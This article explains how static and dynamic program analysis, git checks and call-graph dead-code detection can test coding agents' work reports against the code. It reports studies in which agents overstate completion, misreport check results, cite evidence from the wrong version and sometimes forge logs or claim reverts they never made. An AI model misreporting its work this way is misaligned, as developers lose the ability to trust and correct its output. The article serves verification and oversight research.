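# Program analysis as an independent check on whether an AI coding agent's changes took effect

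## What it means for a code change to take effect

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a software task. A developer describes the task in ordinary words, and the agent works on it alone, then writes a work report saying what it changed and achieved. The report is sometimes wrong. Program analysis, the family of methods by which one program examines another, lets the developer compare the report with the code. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) says compilers have used these methods since the early 1960s. How well they work as a check depends on what the developer wants to know, because "the change took effect" has at least four meanings, and the weaker ones are much easier to confirm.

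### What the developer receives

GitHub, the largest host of shared code, runs its own coding agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets a temporary development environment, reads through the repository (the project's files and their history), edits files on a branch (a separate line of versions), runs tests and other automated checks, and opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another.

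The code change an agent submits includes a diff and a description. The diff lists the lines that differ between the old and new versions, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. Software computes the diff from the files, but the agent writes the description in prose, so the description may not match the diff.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) defines a work report as any complete account that an agent gives of its work at some point in a conversation, such as a pull request description, and a claim as each checkable statement in it. More than a third of the reports sampled contained a false or unsupported claim. An agent can make such claims without intending to deceive, because it writes the report from the text in its context without checking the repository. *Engineering Reliable Coding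 Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) relates a practitioner's story of an agent that resumed a task with a nearly complete checklist but no uncommitted edits, because the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The second agent ticked off the remaining steps, also changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

Program analysis offers two ways to check whether a code change took effect. Static analysis draws conclusions from the code without running it. It can cover all possible runs at once, but its results are approximate. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens, so its results are exact but apply only to the runs it records.

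*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports an experiment that undid agents' edits piece by piece and discarded each piece if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. Only 46.3% of the discarded pieces were unneeded. Most of the others implemented behaviour that no test exercised.

### Four edits to one web page

The following diff changes a small web handler, the function that a web server runs when a browser asks for a page, in this case a list of security findings. Before the edits, the handler fetched up to 100 rows from a database and returned them in order by identifier.

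```diff
-def fetch(limit=100):
+def fetch(limit=20000):
     return db.query("SELECT id, severity FROM findings LIMIT ?", limit)

 def dedupe(rows):
     return list({row["id"]: row for row in rows}.values())

+def export_csv(rows):
+    return "\n".join(f"{row['id']},{row['severity']}" for row in rows)
+
 @app.get("/findings")
 def list_findings():
     rows = fetch(limit=100)
-    rows = sorted(rows, key=lambda row: row["id"])
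+    dedupe(rows)
+    rows = sorted(rows, key=lambda row: row["severity"])
     return to_json(rows)
```

Suppose that no other code calls these functions, that `db.query` returns an ordinary list, and that a higher severity number means a worse finding. The agent's work report contains four claims:

- (a) Users can now export findings as a CSV file.
- (b) Duplicate findings no longer appear.
- (c) The page now loads up to 20,000 findings.
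- (d) The most severe findings come first.

All four are false, and the reasons differ.

### Present, reachable, influential, and as claimed

An edit is **present** if it is in the version that should receive it. All four edits are present if the developer merges the branch with this diff. But an agent can push an edit after the merge. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

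An edit is **reachable** if some run of the program from a real entry point can execute the changed code. An entry point is a place where something outside the program starts it, such as a main function, a scheduled job, or the address `/findings` in the example. Edit (a) is not reachable. The function `export_csv` is in the file and would work if called, but no button, address or other function calls it.

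An edit is **influential** if the changed code can alter an output the user cares about. Edit (b) runs on every request but is not influential, because `dedupe` returns a new list without duplicates and the handler ignores it and sorts the original rows. Edit (c) is not influential either, because it changes a default value that applies only when the caller gives none, and the only caller passes 100. Edit (c) is based on a real case. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, while the interface kept passing 100.

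Under that definition, whether a change is influential depends on which outputs the user cares about. The useless call to `dedupe` takes a little time, so it is influential for someone who measures response times. Influence also depends on small details of the surrounding code. If `db.query` returned a one-pass cursor, which yields each row once and is then empty, `dedupe` would use up the rows and the page would come out blank, so the call would be influential, though not in a way anyone had promised.

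In the strongest sense, a change takes effect when it produces the **claimed behaviour**. Edit (d) changes the page, since the rows are now sorted by severity, but Python's `sorted` uses ascending order by default, so the least severe findings come first. Yang and colleagues found a milder case, in which a list described in a report as having "infinite scroll" fetched its next page only when the user pressed a "Load more" button.

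| Edit | Present | Reachable | Influential | Claimed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) export function | yes | no | no | no |
| (b) de-duplication | yes | yes | no | no |
| (c) default limit | yes | yes | no | no |
| (d) sort order | yes | yes | yes | no |

This ordering applies when an agent claims that its edit changes the program's behaviour. If an agent tidies code and reports "no change in behaviour", evidence that the edit is influential would count against the claim. A deletion leaves no new code to reach, so the question is whether a run could have reached the deleted code.

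Decades ago, software testers described a similar sequence of conditions to explain why tests miss faults. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), a test can detect a fault only if the run reaches the faulty code, the fault changes ("infects") the program's state, and the infection propagates to the output. A later version adds that the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong, a condition called revealability in lecture slides from George Mason University.

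Applied to an intended change instead of a fault, this ladder splits "influential" into two steps and separates edits (b) and (c). Edit (b) alters the request's state, because a new list exists for an instant, but the alteration does not propagate. Edit (c) leaves `limit` equal to 100 inside `fetch`, so there is nothing to propagate. Research on changing programs draws the same distinction. *A Snowballing Literature Study on Test Amplification* (2017) surveys methods that look for inputs that execute changed code and propagate its effect to an observable point.

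Many programmers use "dead code" for code that can never run. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* explains that the C coding standard MISRA C calls this "unreachable code" and uses "dead code" for code that runs without affecting what the program does. The most common case of dead code in the MISRA sense, according to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 2.2*, is an operation whose result goes unused, as in edit (b). AdaCore adds that dead code in this sense is much harder to detect than unreachable code, because the tool has to link every statement to its effect on visible behaviour.

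### Two graphs of a program

Most static methods begin by turning the code into a graph. In a function's control-flow graph, each statement is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the second can run directly after the first. For `list_findings`, the graph is a single line: fetch, de-duplicate, sort, return. An `if` adds a fork, and a loop adds an arrow back to an earlier statement. A statement can never run if no path of arrows leads to it from the start of the function.

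The Software Engineering Institute's coding rule *MSC07-C. Detect and remove dead code* traces the vulnerability CVE-2014-1266 to a stray `goto fail` line in Apple's code for secure connections. The line looked as if it belonged to the `if` above it, but it ran every time and jumped past the call that verified the server's signature, so that call was in the source but unreachable.

A call graph does the same job between functions. Each function is a node, and an arrow leads from one function to another if the first can call the second. In the example, arrows run from `list_findings` to `fetch`, `dedupe`, `sorted` and `to_json`, but no arrow leads to `export_csv`.

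A function can run only if a path of calls leads to it from an entry point, regardless of which functions it calls itself. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents a small example where function `a` calls function `b`, and `main` also calls `b`. Nothing calls `a`, so agents should remove `a` and keep `b`. In the web page example, no function in the file calls `list_findings` either, but the web framework calls it because of the line `@app.get("/findings")`. An analysis that doesn't account for this would report the whole page as unreachable.

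Neither graph reveals the fault in edit (b), because the call to `dedupe` is on the only path through the handler and appears as an edge in the call graph. To find the fault, an analysis has to follow the returned list and determine that it is never used.

### Alarms, false alarms and misses

An **alarm** is a check's verdict that a change had no effect or that a claim is false. A **false alarm** is an alarm on a change that took effect or on a true claim. A **miss** is a change without effect, or a false claim, that raises no alarm. A call-graph check that flags `export_csv` and passes the other three edits has raised one correct alarm and made three misses. If it also flags `list_findings`, it has raised a false alarm.

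The usual terms are "false positive" and "false negative", but published work uses them in opposite senses. Møller and Schwartzbach use "false positive" to mean a spurious warning, which is a false alarm. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models to check economic theory, also uses it this way, for unfounded objections. But in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), where a program grades the work of coding agents, a false positive is incorrect work that the grader accepted, which is a miss. *Veritas* (2026) also uses "positive" to mean acceptance, so its true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions that a check accepts.

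*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* counts 28 defects in its graders, including 24 false negatives, which denied credit to correct work (false alarms), and 2 false positives, which let bad work through (misses). In static analysis, a false negative is a miss, so a reader used to that meaning would think the 24 defects had let bad work through.

### Why no check is right about every program

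Presence concerns only the text of the code, so a tool can check it by comparing files. The other three senses concern what a program does when it runs. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that if the answer to a question depends only on a program's behaviour, and is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

The argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a function `does_halt` always answered this question correctly. Course notes from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, describe a program that keeps looping for as long as `does_halt` returns "yes" about that program. The program runs forever if the answer is "yes" and stops at once if the answer is "no". Both answers are wrong, so `does_halt` cannot exist.

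No algorithm can determine for every code change whether it affects a program's output. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P, make the web handler run P just before it sorts the rows, and let the edit under test reverse the sort order. The edit changes the page if P finishes, but changes nothing if P runs forever, because the handler never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P halts, which no algorithm can do in general. Møller and Schwartzbach make the same argument with a variable that changes its value only if some other program stops. They also prove that even among programs that always finish, no analysis can decide in every case whether a program may fail.

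Despite the theorem, a competent reader can check each of the four edits in a minute. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong for every program, so a tool that must handle any program has to answer "unknown" sometimes or accept errors, and its designers can choose which errors. If the tool's call graph includes every call that might happen, it raises an alarm only when there is no route to the code, so it avoids false alarms about reachability but misses some code that never runs. If the graph includes only the calls the tool can confirm, it can raise false alarms about code that does run, such as `list_findings`, which the framework calls.

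"Sound" means different things for different tools. Møller and Schwartzbach note that people call a verification tool sound if it misses no errors of the kind it looks for, and a testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine. They add that analysers for real languages often give up soundness for speed and precision, for instance where a Java program calls a function by a name computed at run time. Such tools can both miss genuine errors and report false ones.

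Running the program has its own bias, because it can show that a change has an effect more easily than it can show that a change has none. A single request that executes a new line proves that the line is reachable. If the old and new versions return different pages for the same input, the edit is influential, as long as the program is otherwise repeatable. But code that never ran under test may be unreachable, or, as AdaCore warns, the tests may have gaps. For example, a thousand requests in which `limit` stays at 100 do not prove that every caller sets it.

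## What coding agents wrongly claim, and how often

Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports from real coding sessions (37.24%). Of those 162 reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. A study of pull requests reported a figure of 1.7%. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

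### The sample behind the 37%

The sessions come from the public dataset *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers join by installing a tool that logs their conversations with coding agents and links each one to the resulting code. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, and about 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. These developers are volunteers and early adopters. Yang and colleagues add that sessions whose output the developer abandoned may leave no log, so the dataset may underrepresent failures.

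The study drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. Excluding reports that were not about work or whose scope was unclear left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another verified the result. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. The records had to contradict the claim, or the claim had to go beyond what they showed, so some unfaithful claims may happen to be true.

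With 435 reports, random sampling error alone is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues say the figure describes their sample and does not estimate the rate for the whole dataset. They left claims they could not decide out of the count but kept the reports in the denominator, which lowers the figure.

The rate for single claims is lower, at about one in five. Yang and colleagues do not state this rate, but their accuracy figures for FaithDetector, the model-based detector they tested on 2,356 claims, imply that roughly 480 of those claims were unfaithful.

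### Eleven kinds of unfaithful claim

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error. They started from 1,221 complaints about inaccurate reports that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had labelled. They ended with 339 claims, which they sorted into eleven subtypes under four headings:

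- **Overstated task success**, 235 claims (69.3%): the work covers less, or achieves less, than the report says.
- **Misreported observations**, 45 claims (13.3%): a number, an action or the result of a check is wrong.
- **Faulty technical explanations**, 42 claims (12.4%): the report asserts a cause or a technical rule without grounds.
- **Misattributed evidence**, 28 claims (8.3%): real work or a real result belongs to a different file, feature or version.

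The percentages add up to more than 100 because a claim can fall under several headings. Two authors classified the claims independently, with an average agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.757, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Case r7420 is a typical overstatement. The user wanted a dropdown list for choosing a domain. The agent updated one form and the backend, and the build passed. The agent then reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate inline controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.

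Edit (c) in the web page example, which raised a default limit, is based on case r7419. The agent promised that a refresh would show "all HIGH+CRITICAL findings", but the refresh requested 100 results too.

Case r4055, in which the agent said a fix was "already on that PR", belongs under misattributed evidence. The agent had pushed the fix for the release workflow to the branch, but only after the merge.

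In case r4587, the agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the project). Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

The agent had done real work in all four cases, and some of the evidence it cited was real too. Agents also sometimes invent work or evidence outright. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) catalogues 86 incidents in which an agent made an unsupported claim to have done something. In one, the agent repeatedly said it had reverted a configuration when it had not. The paper lists another 53 incidents of forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. These counts can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the study collected incidents rather than sampling ordinary work.

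### Why pull request descriptions look more accurate

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 406 of them (1.7%) had highly inconsistent descriptions. Their measure is a simple formula with no language model in it:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures how well the length of the description matches the amount of changed code, $s_f$ whether the kinds of file it mentions (tests, for example) are among the changed files, and $s_t$ whether its wording suits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent.

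On 600 pull requests that two authors had labelled by hand, the formula had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. About a quarter of its alarms were false, and it missed almost half of the clearly misaligned descriptions. The published ratios imply that it caught 23 of 42 such descriptions and raised 8 false alarms. These results probably overstate the formula's accuracy a little, because Gong and colleagues also used labelled data to choose the threshold.

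Gong and colleagues then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly misaligned. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was "phantom changes", where the description claims a change that the agent did not implement. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder text. Because the 432 cases were partly selected for their low scores, the 45.4% figure does not measure how common phantom changes are in pull requests generally.

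The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects the rate:

| | Yang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | reports with at least one unfaithful claim | pull requests whose description as a whole fits the diff badly |
| Partly wrong text | counts | does not count |
| Evidence | the conversation and tool records | the description and the diff |
| Method | human annotators | a formula with a threshold |
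| Agents | SWE-chat users, mostly with Claude Code | 72% OpenAI Codex, under 1% Claude Code |
| Date of the work | 2026 | a dataset assembled in 2025 |

The formula's misses explain little of the gap. It passed 569 of the 600 labelled pull requests, and only 19 of those (about 3%) were clearly misaligned. The standard and the evidence matter more. In the web page example, a description saying that the findings page "now loads up to 20,000 findings" would closely match the diff, which contains that number, but the claim is false because a line elsewhere passes 100. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity between descriptions and diffs, but that similarity doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

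The share of pull requests flagged also varied by agent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

### Complaints, unchecked edits and omissions

Tang and colleagues combined SWE-chat with exported conversations from another logging tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. In one, a developer asked for a full check that a task was finished, and the agent answered that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because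 the database lacked a required column.

That percentage is a share of complaints, not sessions, and it excludes false claims that the developer missed or fixed without comment. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per user message fell, while the share involving inaccurate reports rose. The rise may partly reflect a change in the sample, because command-line sessions became more common later in the period, and misreporting made up a larger share of complaints there (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). Within each setting, the rise was not statistically significant.

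Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often an agent had any fresh evidence for saying it was done. They divided 45 GitHub Copilot sessions from one developer into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent ran no check after its last edit in an estimated 23.4% of the episodes that changed code (95% interval 17.1–35.7%). It marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) without running a check between the edit and the mark.

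Khan and Kumar's rules count many actions as checks, including compiling the code, running the changed script and opening the page in a browser. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. A check counts whether or not it passed. The first author audited 30 episodes that the final rules had labelled unchecked and found that 25 really were. The 23.4% figure allows for such errors. An unchecked edit may still be correct, so these figures measure how often an agent reports without fresh evidence, not how often it is wrong.

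In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found cases where the missing check led to a false claim. In their benchmark, coding agents build, extend or tune other agents. The researchers counted a final report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it. They found 6 of 42 reports on building an agent and 3 of 19 on tuning one to be unsupported. In four of the six reports on building, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, whereas the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure.

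In 28 of the 33 deliveries for tasks that extended an existing product, some added capability was missing, never called or only partly executed. One delivery passed every validity check but left four of its five required output categories empty on every test case.

A report can also mislead by omission. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record recovered 92.7% of the answers, compared with 52.0% for readers with only the agent's reports. A check that tests a report's claims one by one will miss what the report leaves out.

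### What could settle each kind of claim

I sorted the subtypes below by which source of evidence I would try first, based on the definitions and example cases that Yang and colleagues published. "Record" means the version-control history, the deployment record or the log of commands.

| Subtype | Claims | Try first | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated completeness | 110 | program analysis | places the change should cover but does not |
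| Work credited to the wrong object | 13 | program analysis | which component the page or service really uses |
| Misreported action history | 13 | record | the diff and the commands |
| Work credited to the wrong version | 12 | record | which commit is merged or running |
| Misreported quantities | 11 | record | a fresh count |
| Overstated condition handling | 71 | test run | behaviour under the promised condition |
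| Intermediate result offered as proof | 56 | test run | the final function, in its real setting |
| Misreported check outcomes | 21 | test run | the full output of the same check |
| Incorrect technical rules | 17 | test run | a counterexample |
| Unsupported causal explanations | 25 | none of these | an experiment that isolates the cause |
| Wrong source of information | 3 | none of these | where the information came from |

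Some claims carry two labels, so the table has 352 entries for 339 claims. A test run is the first check to try for 165 entries (47%), program analysis for 123 (35%) and a record for 36 (10%). None of these would settle the remaining 28 (8%).

The boundaries between categories are rough. Yang and colleagues file case r7419 under condition handling, but a static tool could settle it by following the value 100 from the caller. In cases r5362 and r7156, an early return skips the promised step, which is also visible without running the code. Counting all 110 claims of completeness as checkable by program analysis is optimistic, because whether a job is complete depends on what the user asked for, and the code does not contain the request. In case r7420, a tool could list every control that edits a domain, but somebody has to know that all of them were meant to change.

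A passing test shows only that the code meets the conditions the test checks. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes an agent's repair to the web framework Django. The agent was supposed to make an explicit "flush" command, which forces waiting output to appear, reach the underlying output stream. Instead, it made every write flush the stream and left the explicit command ineffective. The official test passed because it checked only whether any flush had happened.

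The counts also depend on which errors users notice. Users complain about a form with the wrong controls but may never report a useless call that changes nothing visible. Edits without effect are therefore probably more common than this collection suggests, and they are the errors program analysis is best suited to finding.

### Checking that an edit is present

The cheapest checks concern presence. For a project in Git, the most widely used version-control system, two commands cover the common cases:

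```sh
git diff --stat main...agent-branch
git merge-base --is-ancestor 4f2c91e main
```

The first command lists the files that the agent's branch has changed since it split off from `main`. If the list is empty, the branch has no changes to merge, regardless of the description. Gong and colleagues put this first among their quick checks for reviewers, and they advise people who use agents to verify that the agent commits its changes. Edits that are saved but not committed will not appear in the list. The check needs to happen before the merge, because after an ordinary merge the list is empty even for a good branch.

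Khan and Kumar found that 40 of 3,548 edit requests (1.1%) never succeeded. A tool that recorded each edit when it was requested would show all 40 as applied, so a check should examine the files rather than the agent's log of requested edits.

The second command tests whether the history of `main` contains a given commit. Every commit records the commit or commits it was built on, so Git can trace the history back from the newest version. The same test would have failed immediately on the merged version in case r4055. Both commands read the developer's local copy of the project, so that copy must be up to date.

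This test can raise a false alarm because many projects "squash" a branch when they merge it, combining its commits into one with a new identifier. The change is then present although the original commit is not. The test can also miss a problem, since a later commit may have undone the change while the original stays in the history. Comparing the contents of the affected files in the version that matters avoids both errors.

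Detecting a push to the wrong place requires checking the pull request. In case r6748, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. Comparing the pull request's newest commit with the agent's commit would have exposed the error without relying on a person to notice it.

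A common way to check which version of deployed software is running is to store the commit identifier in the program at build time and have the running program return it on request. A health check alone is not enough, because an old version can also be healthy. In case r4587, the health result already included a commit identifier, so comparing it with the commit that contained the fix would have been enough. The identifier has to come from the running process, because the new build can be on disk while the old process still answers requests. If several machines share the work, each needs checking, because an update may have reached only some of them.

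## Is the new code ever run? Dead-code detection and call graphs

An edit can be in the right version of a program and still never run. Dead-code detection finds such code by starting where the program starts, following every step that a run could take, and reporting any code it doesn't reach. These steps are the arrows of the control-flow graph within a function, and of the call graph across the whole program.

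### Unreachable statements within a function

Inside a function, the tool marks every statement it can reach by following arrows from the first statement, and reports the rest. If an agent had put `rows = dedupe(rows)` below `return to_json(rows)` in the web handler, no arrow would lead to the new line, and the tool would report it.

The graph normally has an arrow for both outcomes of every condition, even if one of them never happens. A block under `if EXPORT_ENABLED:` therefore counts as reachable even in a program that sets `EXPORT_ENABLED` to false on its first line and never changes it. To report the block, a tool has to work out the value and delete the impossible arrow. Sometimes the tool shouldn't report such a block. Java compilers must reject a statement placed after a `return`, for example, but the language exempts the body of `if (false)` because programmers use that form to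 switch off debugging code.

### Building a call graph

For a plain function call such as `fetch(limit=100)`, a tool looks up the name and adds one arrow. Method calls are harder. A method is a function that belongs to a class (a type of object), and several classes can have a method with the same name, so which code runs depends on the object. This fragment of Java has three exporters and uses one:

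```java
interface Exporter { String write(List<Row> rows); }
class JsonExporter implements Exporter { /* ... */ }
class CsvExporter  implements Exporter { /* ... */ }
class PdfExporter  implements Exporter { /* ... */ }

static void main(String[] args) {
    Exporter page = new JsonExporter();
    Exporter backup = new CsvExporter();
    System.out.println(page.write(loadRows()));
}
```

Suppose an agent added the CSV and PDF exporters and reported that the program now supports both formats. Neither `write` method ever runs. Whether a tool detects this depends on how it determines which methods the call `page.write(...)` can reach. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) compared three common algorithms for this.

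Class hierarchy analysis uses only information about which classes belong to which type. The variable `page` has the type `Exporter`, so the algorithm adds an arrow to the `write` method of every exporter. All three methods look reachable, so the tool gives no warning.

Rapid type analysis also tracks which classes the program instantiates. It starts in `main`, finds the two `new` expressions there, and adds arrows only to methods of classes instantiated so far. Each newly reached method may instantiate more classes, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes. Nothing creates a `PdfExporter`, so its `write` method gets no arrow and the tool reports it as dead code.

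Points-to analysis keeps a set of possible objects for each variable. The line `page = new JsonExporter()` puts one object in the set for `page`. An assignment copies one variable's set into another's, and a call copies the arguments' sets into those of the function's parameters. The tool needs the call graph to determine which function receives the arguments, but it needs the sets to build the call graph, so it builds both together and stops when neither grows. Here the set for `page` holds only the JSON exporter, so the tool reports both of the agent's methods.

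Even this analysis is approximate, because the version that Helm and colleagues tested, 0-CFA, merges the information from all calls to a method. If one helper function received the JSON exporter from one caller and the CSV exporter from another, 0-CFA would not separate the two calls.

### Choosing entry points and searching the graph

After building the graph, the tool chooses its entry points. For an application these are usually the main functions, according to Helm and colleagues, and for a library they are the functions it offers to other programs. In the web page example, they are the file's top-level code, which runs when the server loads the file, and `list_findings`, which the web framework calls.

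The search keeps a list of functions still to examine and adds each function only once:

| Function examined | Functions it adds to the list |
|---|---|
| top-level code | none |
| `list_findings` | `fetch`, `dedupe`, `sorted`, `to_json` |
| `fetch` | `db.query` |
| `dedupe` | none in this project |

The remaining entries are library functions that call nothing in this file. When the list is empty, the search has visited every function in the file except `export_csv`, so the tool raises an alarm on edit (a).

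Edits (b), (c) and (d) pass. The search visits `dedupe` and `fetch`, and the new sort order is inside the entry point. A call graph doesn't show which values a call passes or whether the caller uses the result.

The search should cover both the old and new versions, because an edit can also cut off code that used to run. If a function was reachable before the edit and is unreachable after it, the agent has disconnected it, whether or not the agent reported it.

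Even a precise algorithm can produce a poor call graph if it starts from the wrong entry points. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) extracted call graphs from 13 tools for Android apps. Most implementations of one precise algorithm, SPARK, included 11–14% of an app's own methods. The tool SootFX used the same algorithm but included only 1%, because it started only from threads (parts of a program that run side by side). Samhi and colleagues concluded that entry points matter at least as much as the algorithm.

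In Python projects, reachability analysis can miss functions when it doesn't recognize the program's entry point. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, started from top-level code and functions named `main`. In the project fabric, only 1 of 81 functions was reachable from there, even in a call graph built by hand, because fabric declares its entry point in the package's metadata. The entry script of another project, autojump, was missing from the graph because its filename didn't end in `.py`.

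Whoever sets up the analysis must also decide whether tests count as entry points. If they do, `export_csv` becomes reachable as soon as the agent writes a test for it, although users still cannot export anything. A check on an agent's claim should therefore search from the program's real entry points and separately list functions that only tests reach. In a library, every public function is usually an entry point, so the check won't flag a new public function even if nothing calls it.

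### What surplus and missing edges do

Dead-code detection misses dead code when the call graph has surplus edges, and raises false alarms when edges are missing. In the exporter example, class hierarchy analysis missed both dead methods because its call graph had two surplus edges.

Researchers measure these faults using precision and recall. A call graph's precision is the share of its calls that can happen, and its recall is the share of possible calls that it contains. Low precision causes a dead-code detector to miss dead code, while low recall causes it to report live code as dead.

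Missing edges have a different effect in security work. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) point out in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* that a tool that tracks untrusted data through a program can overlook a leak if the call graph is missing a call.

So a call graph that suits one use can be a bad choice for another. In *Striking a Balance*, Utture, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a program to remove doubtful edges from call graphs. Removing them cut the false-alarm rate of a tool that looks for null-pointer errors (uses of an object that isn't there) from 73% to 23%. A dead-code detector using the same pruned graph would miss less dead code, but it could report live code as dead wherever the program had removed a genuine edge.

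The errors also spread. If the only edge into a function is missing, everything that only this function calls looks dead as well.

### Why tools leave edges out

Some calls don't name the function they reach. The exporter program could read the name of a class from a settings file and create the object from that text:

```java
Exporter page = (Exporter) Class.forName(settings.get("exporter")).newInstance();
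```

Java programmers call this reflection. If the settings file names the class `PdfExporter`, the PDF exporter runs, although no line of the program contains `new PdfExporter()`. Rapid type analysis would then wrongly report that the exporter never runs. Rafieian and colleagues give an example in which the line above the reflective call sets the name to a fixed string. The Java analyser OPAL still misses the call, because it handles a string written directly into `Class.forName` but not one held in a variable.

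Call graphs can also miss calls made by a framework. Samhi and colleagues give the example of a standard Android class for background work, where the app calls `execute()` and Android then calls the app's `doInBackground` method. The app's code contains no call to `doInBackground`, and tools often don't analyse the framework's code because it is so large. In the 1,000 apps that the researchers ran, about a sixth of the methods that executed had no caller inside the app.

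Functions passed as values cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues, 2023) shows a program that passes a function to `setTimeout`, which makes the browser call it six seconds later. An analyser that doesn't know what `setTimeout` does will report the function and everything it calls as dead. The sort key in edit (d) of the web page example is also a function of this kind, a small unnamed one that `list_findings` passes to `sorted` but never calls directly.

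A tool could avoid these false alarms by assuming that a reflective call can reach any class and that a function passed as a value can run at any time. The graph would then take much longer to build, and it would connect almost everything to almost everything, so most dead code would appear reachable. Practical tools usually model ordinary calls cautiously and leave out some or all of those that are hard to resolve.

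The programming-language researcher Benjamin Livshits and colleagues named this compromise "soundiness". A soundy analysis covers every possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately leaves out behaviour that comes from a few difficult ones. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, Livshits and colleagues asked researchers to compare such tools with what programs do when they run, and to report the effects of the omissions.

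### Running code that a tool had judged unreachable

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski made that comparison for Joern, an open-source tool that turns source code into a graph that users can query. They tested it on two Python command-line programs: asciinema, which records and replays terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which lists the subdomains of a website. They treated more code as entry points than the programs really start from, which could only reduce the number of functions judged unreachable.

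In asciinema, the search reached 11 of 134 functions and marked the other 123 as unreachable. When the researchers ran the program with a coverage tool, which records the lines that execute, 113 of those 123 functions ran (92%). In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked as unreachable ran (79%). The true error counts may be higher, because the tests didn't exercise all the code. For instance, Sublist3r had no network connection, so the code that handles successful search results never executed.

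The researchers wrote some of the asciinema tests after seeing Joern's results, but the project's own integration script, which they left unchanged, executed 86 of the 123 functions (70%).

These percentages are not general error rates. The benchmark has five Python projects with hand-drawn call graphs, and the researchers chose the two in which Joern's graph differed from the hand-drawn one. In a third project, the hand-drawn graph matched all 23 of Joern's "unreachable" results, but nobody ran the code to check whether both graphs were wrong. The set-up could not handle the entry points of the other two projects, fabric and autojump.

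Four missing edges caused 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts. When asciinema starts, it stores a class for each subcommand, for example with `set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)`. Later it creates an object with `args.cmd(...)` and calls the object's `execute()` method. A tool can follow this only if it can determine which classes `cmd` may hold. Adding three edges restored the route to playback and recording and made 27 of the executed functions reachable. Adding one more, for a call through a parameter whose default value is the function `pty.record`, made another 23 reachable. Correcting all 113 verdicts took 50 edges in total, most of which made only one function reachable.

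In Sublist3r, the main function goes through a list of search-engine classes and creates an object from each. Adding one call-graph edge from that function to one of the classes corrected 11 of the 19 wrong verdicts, and adding seven edges corrected all 19.

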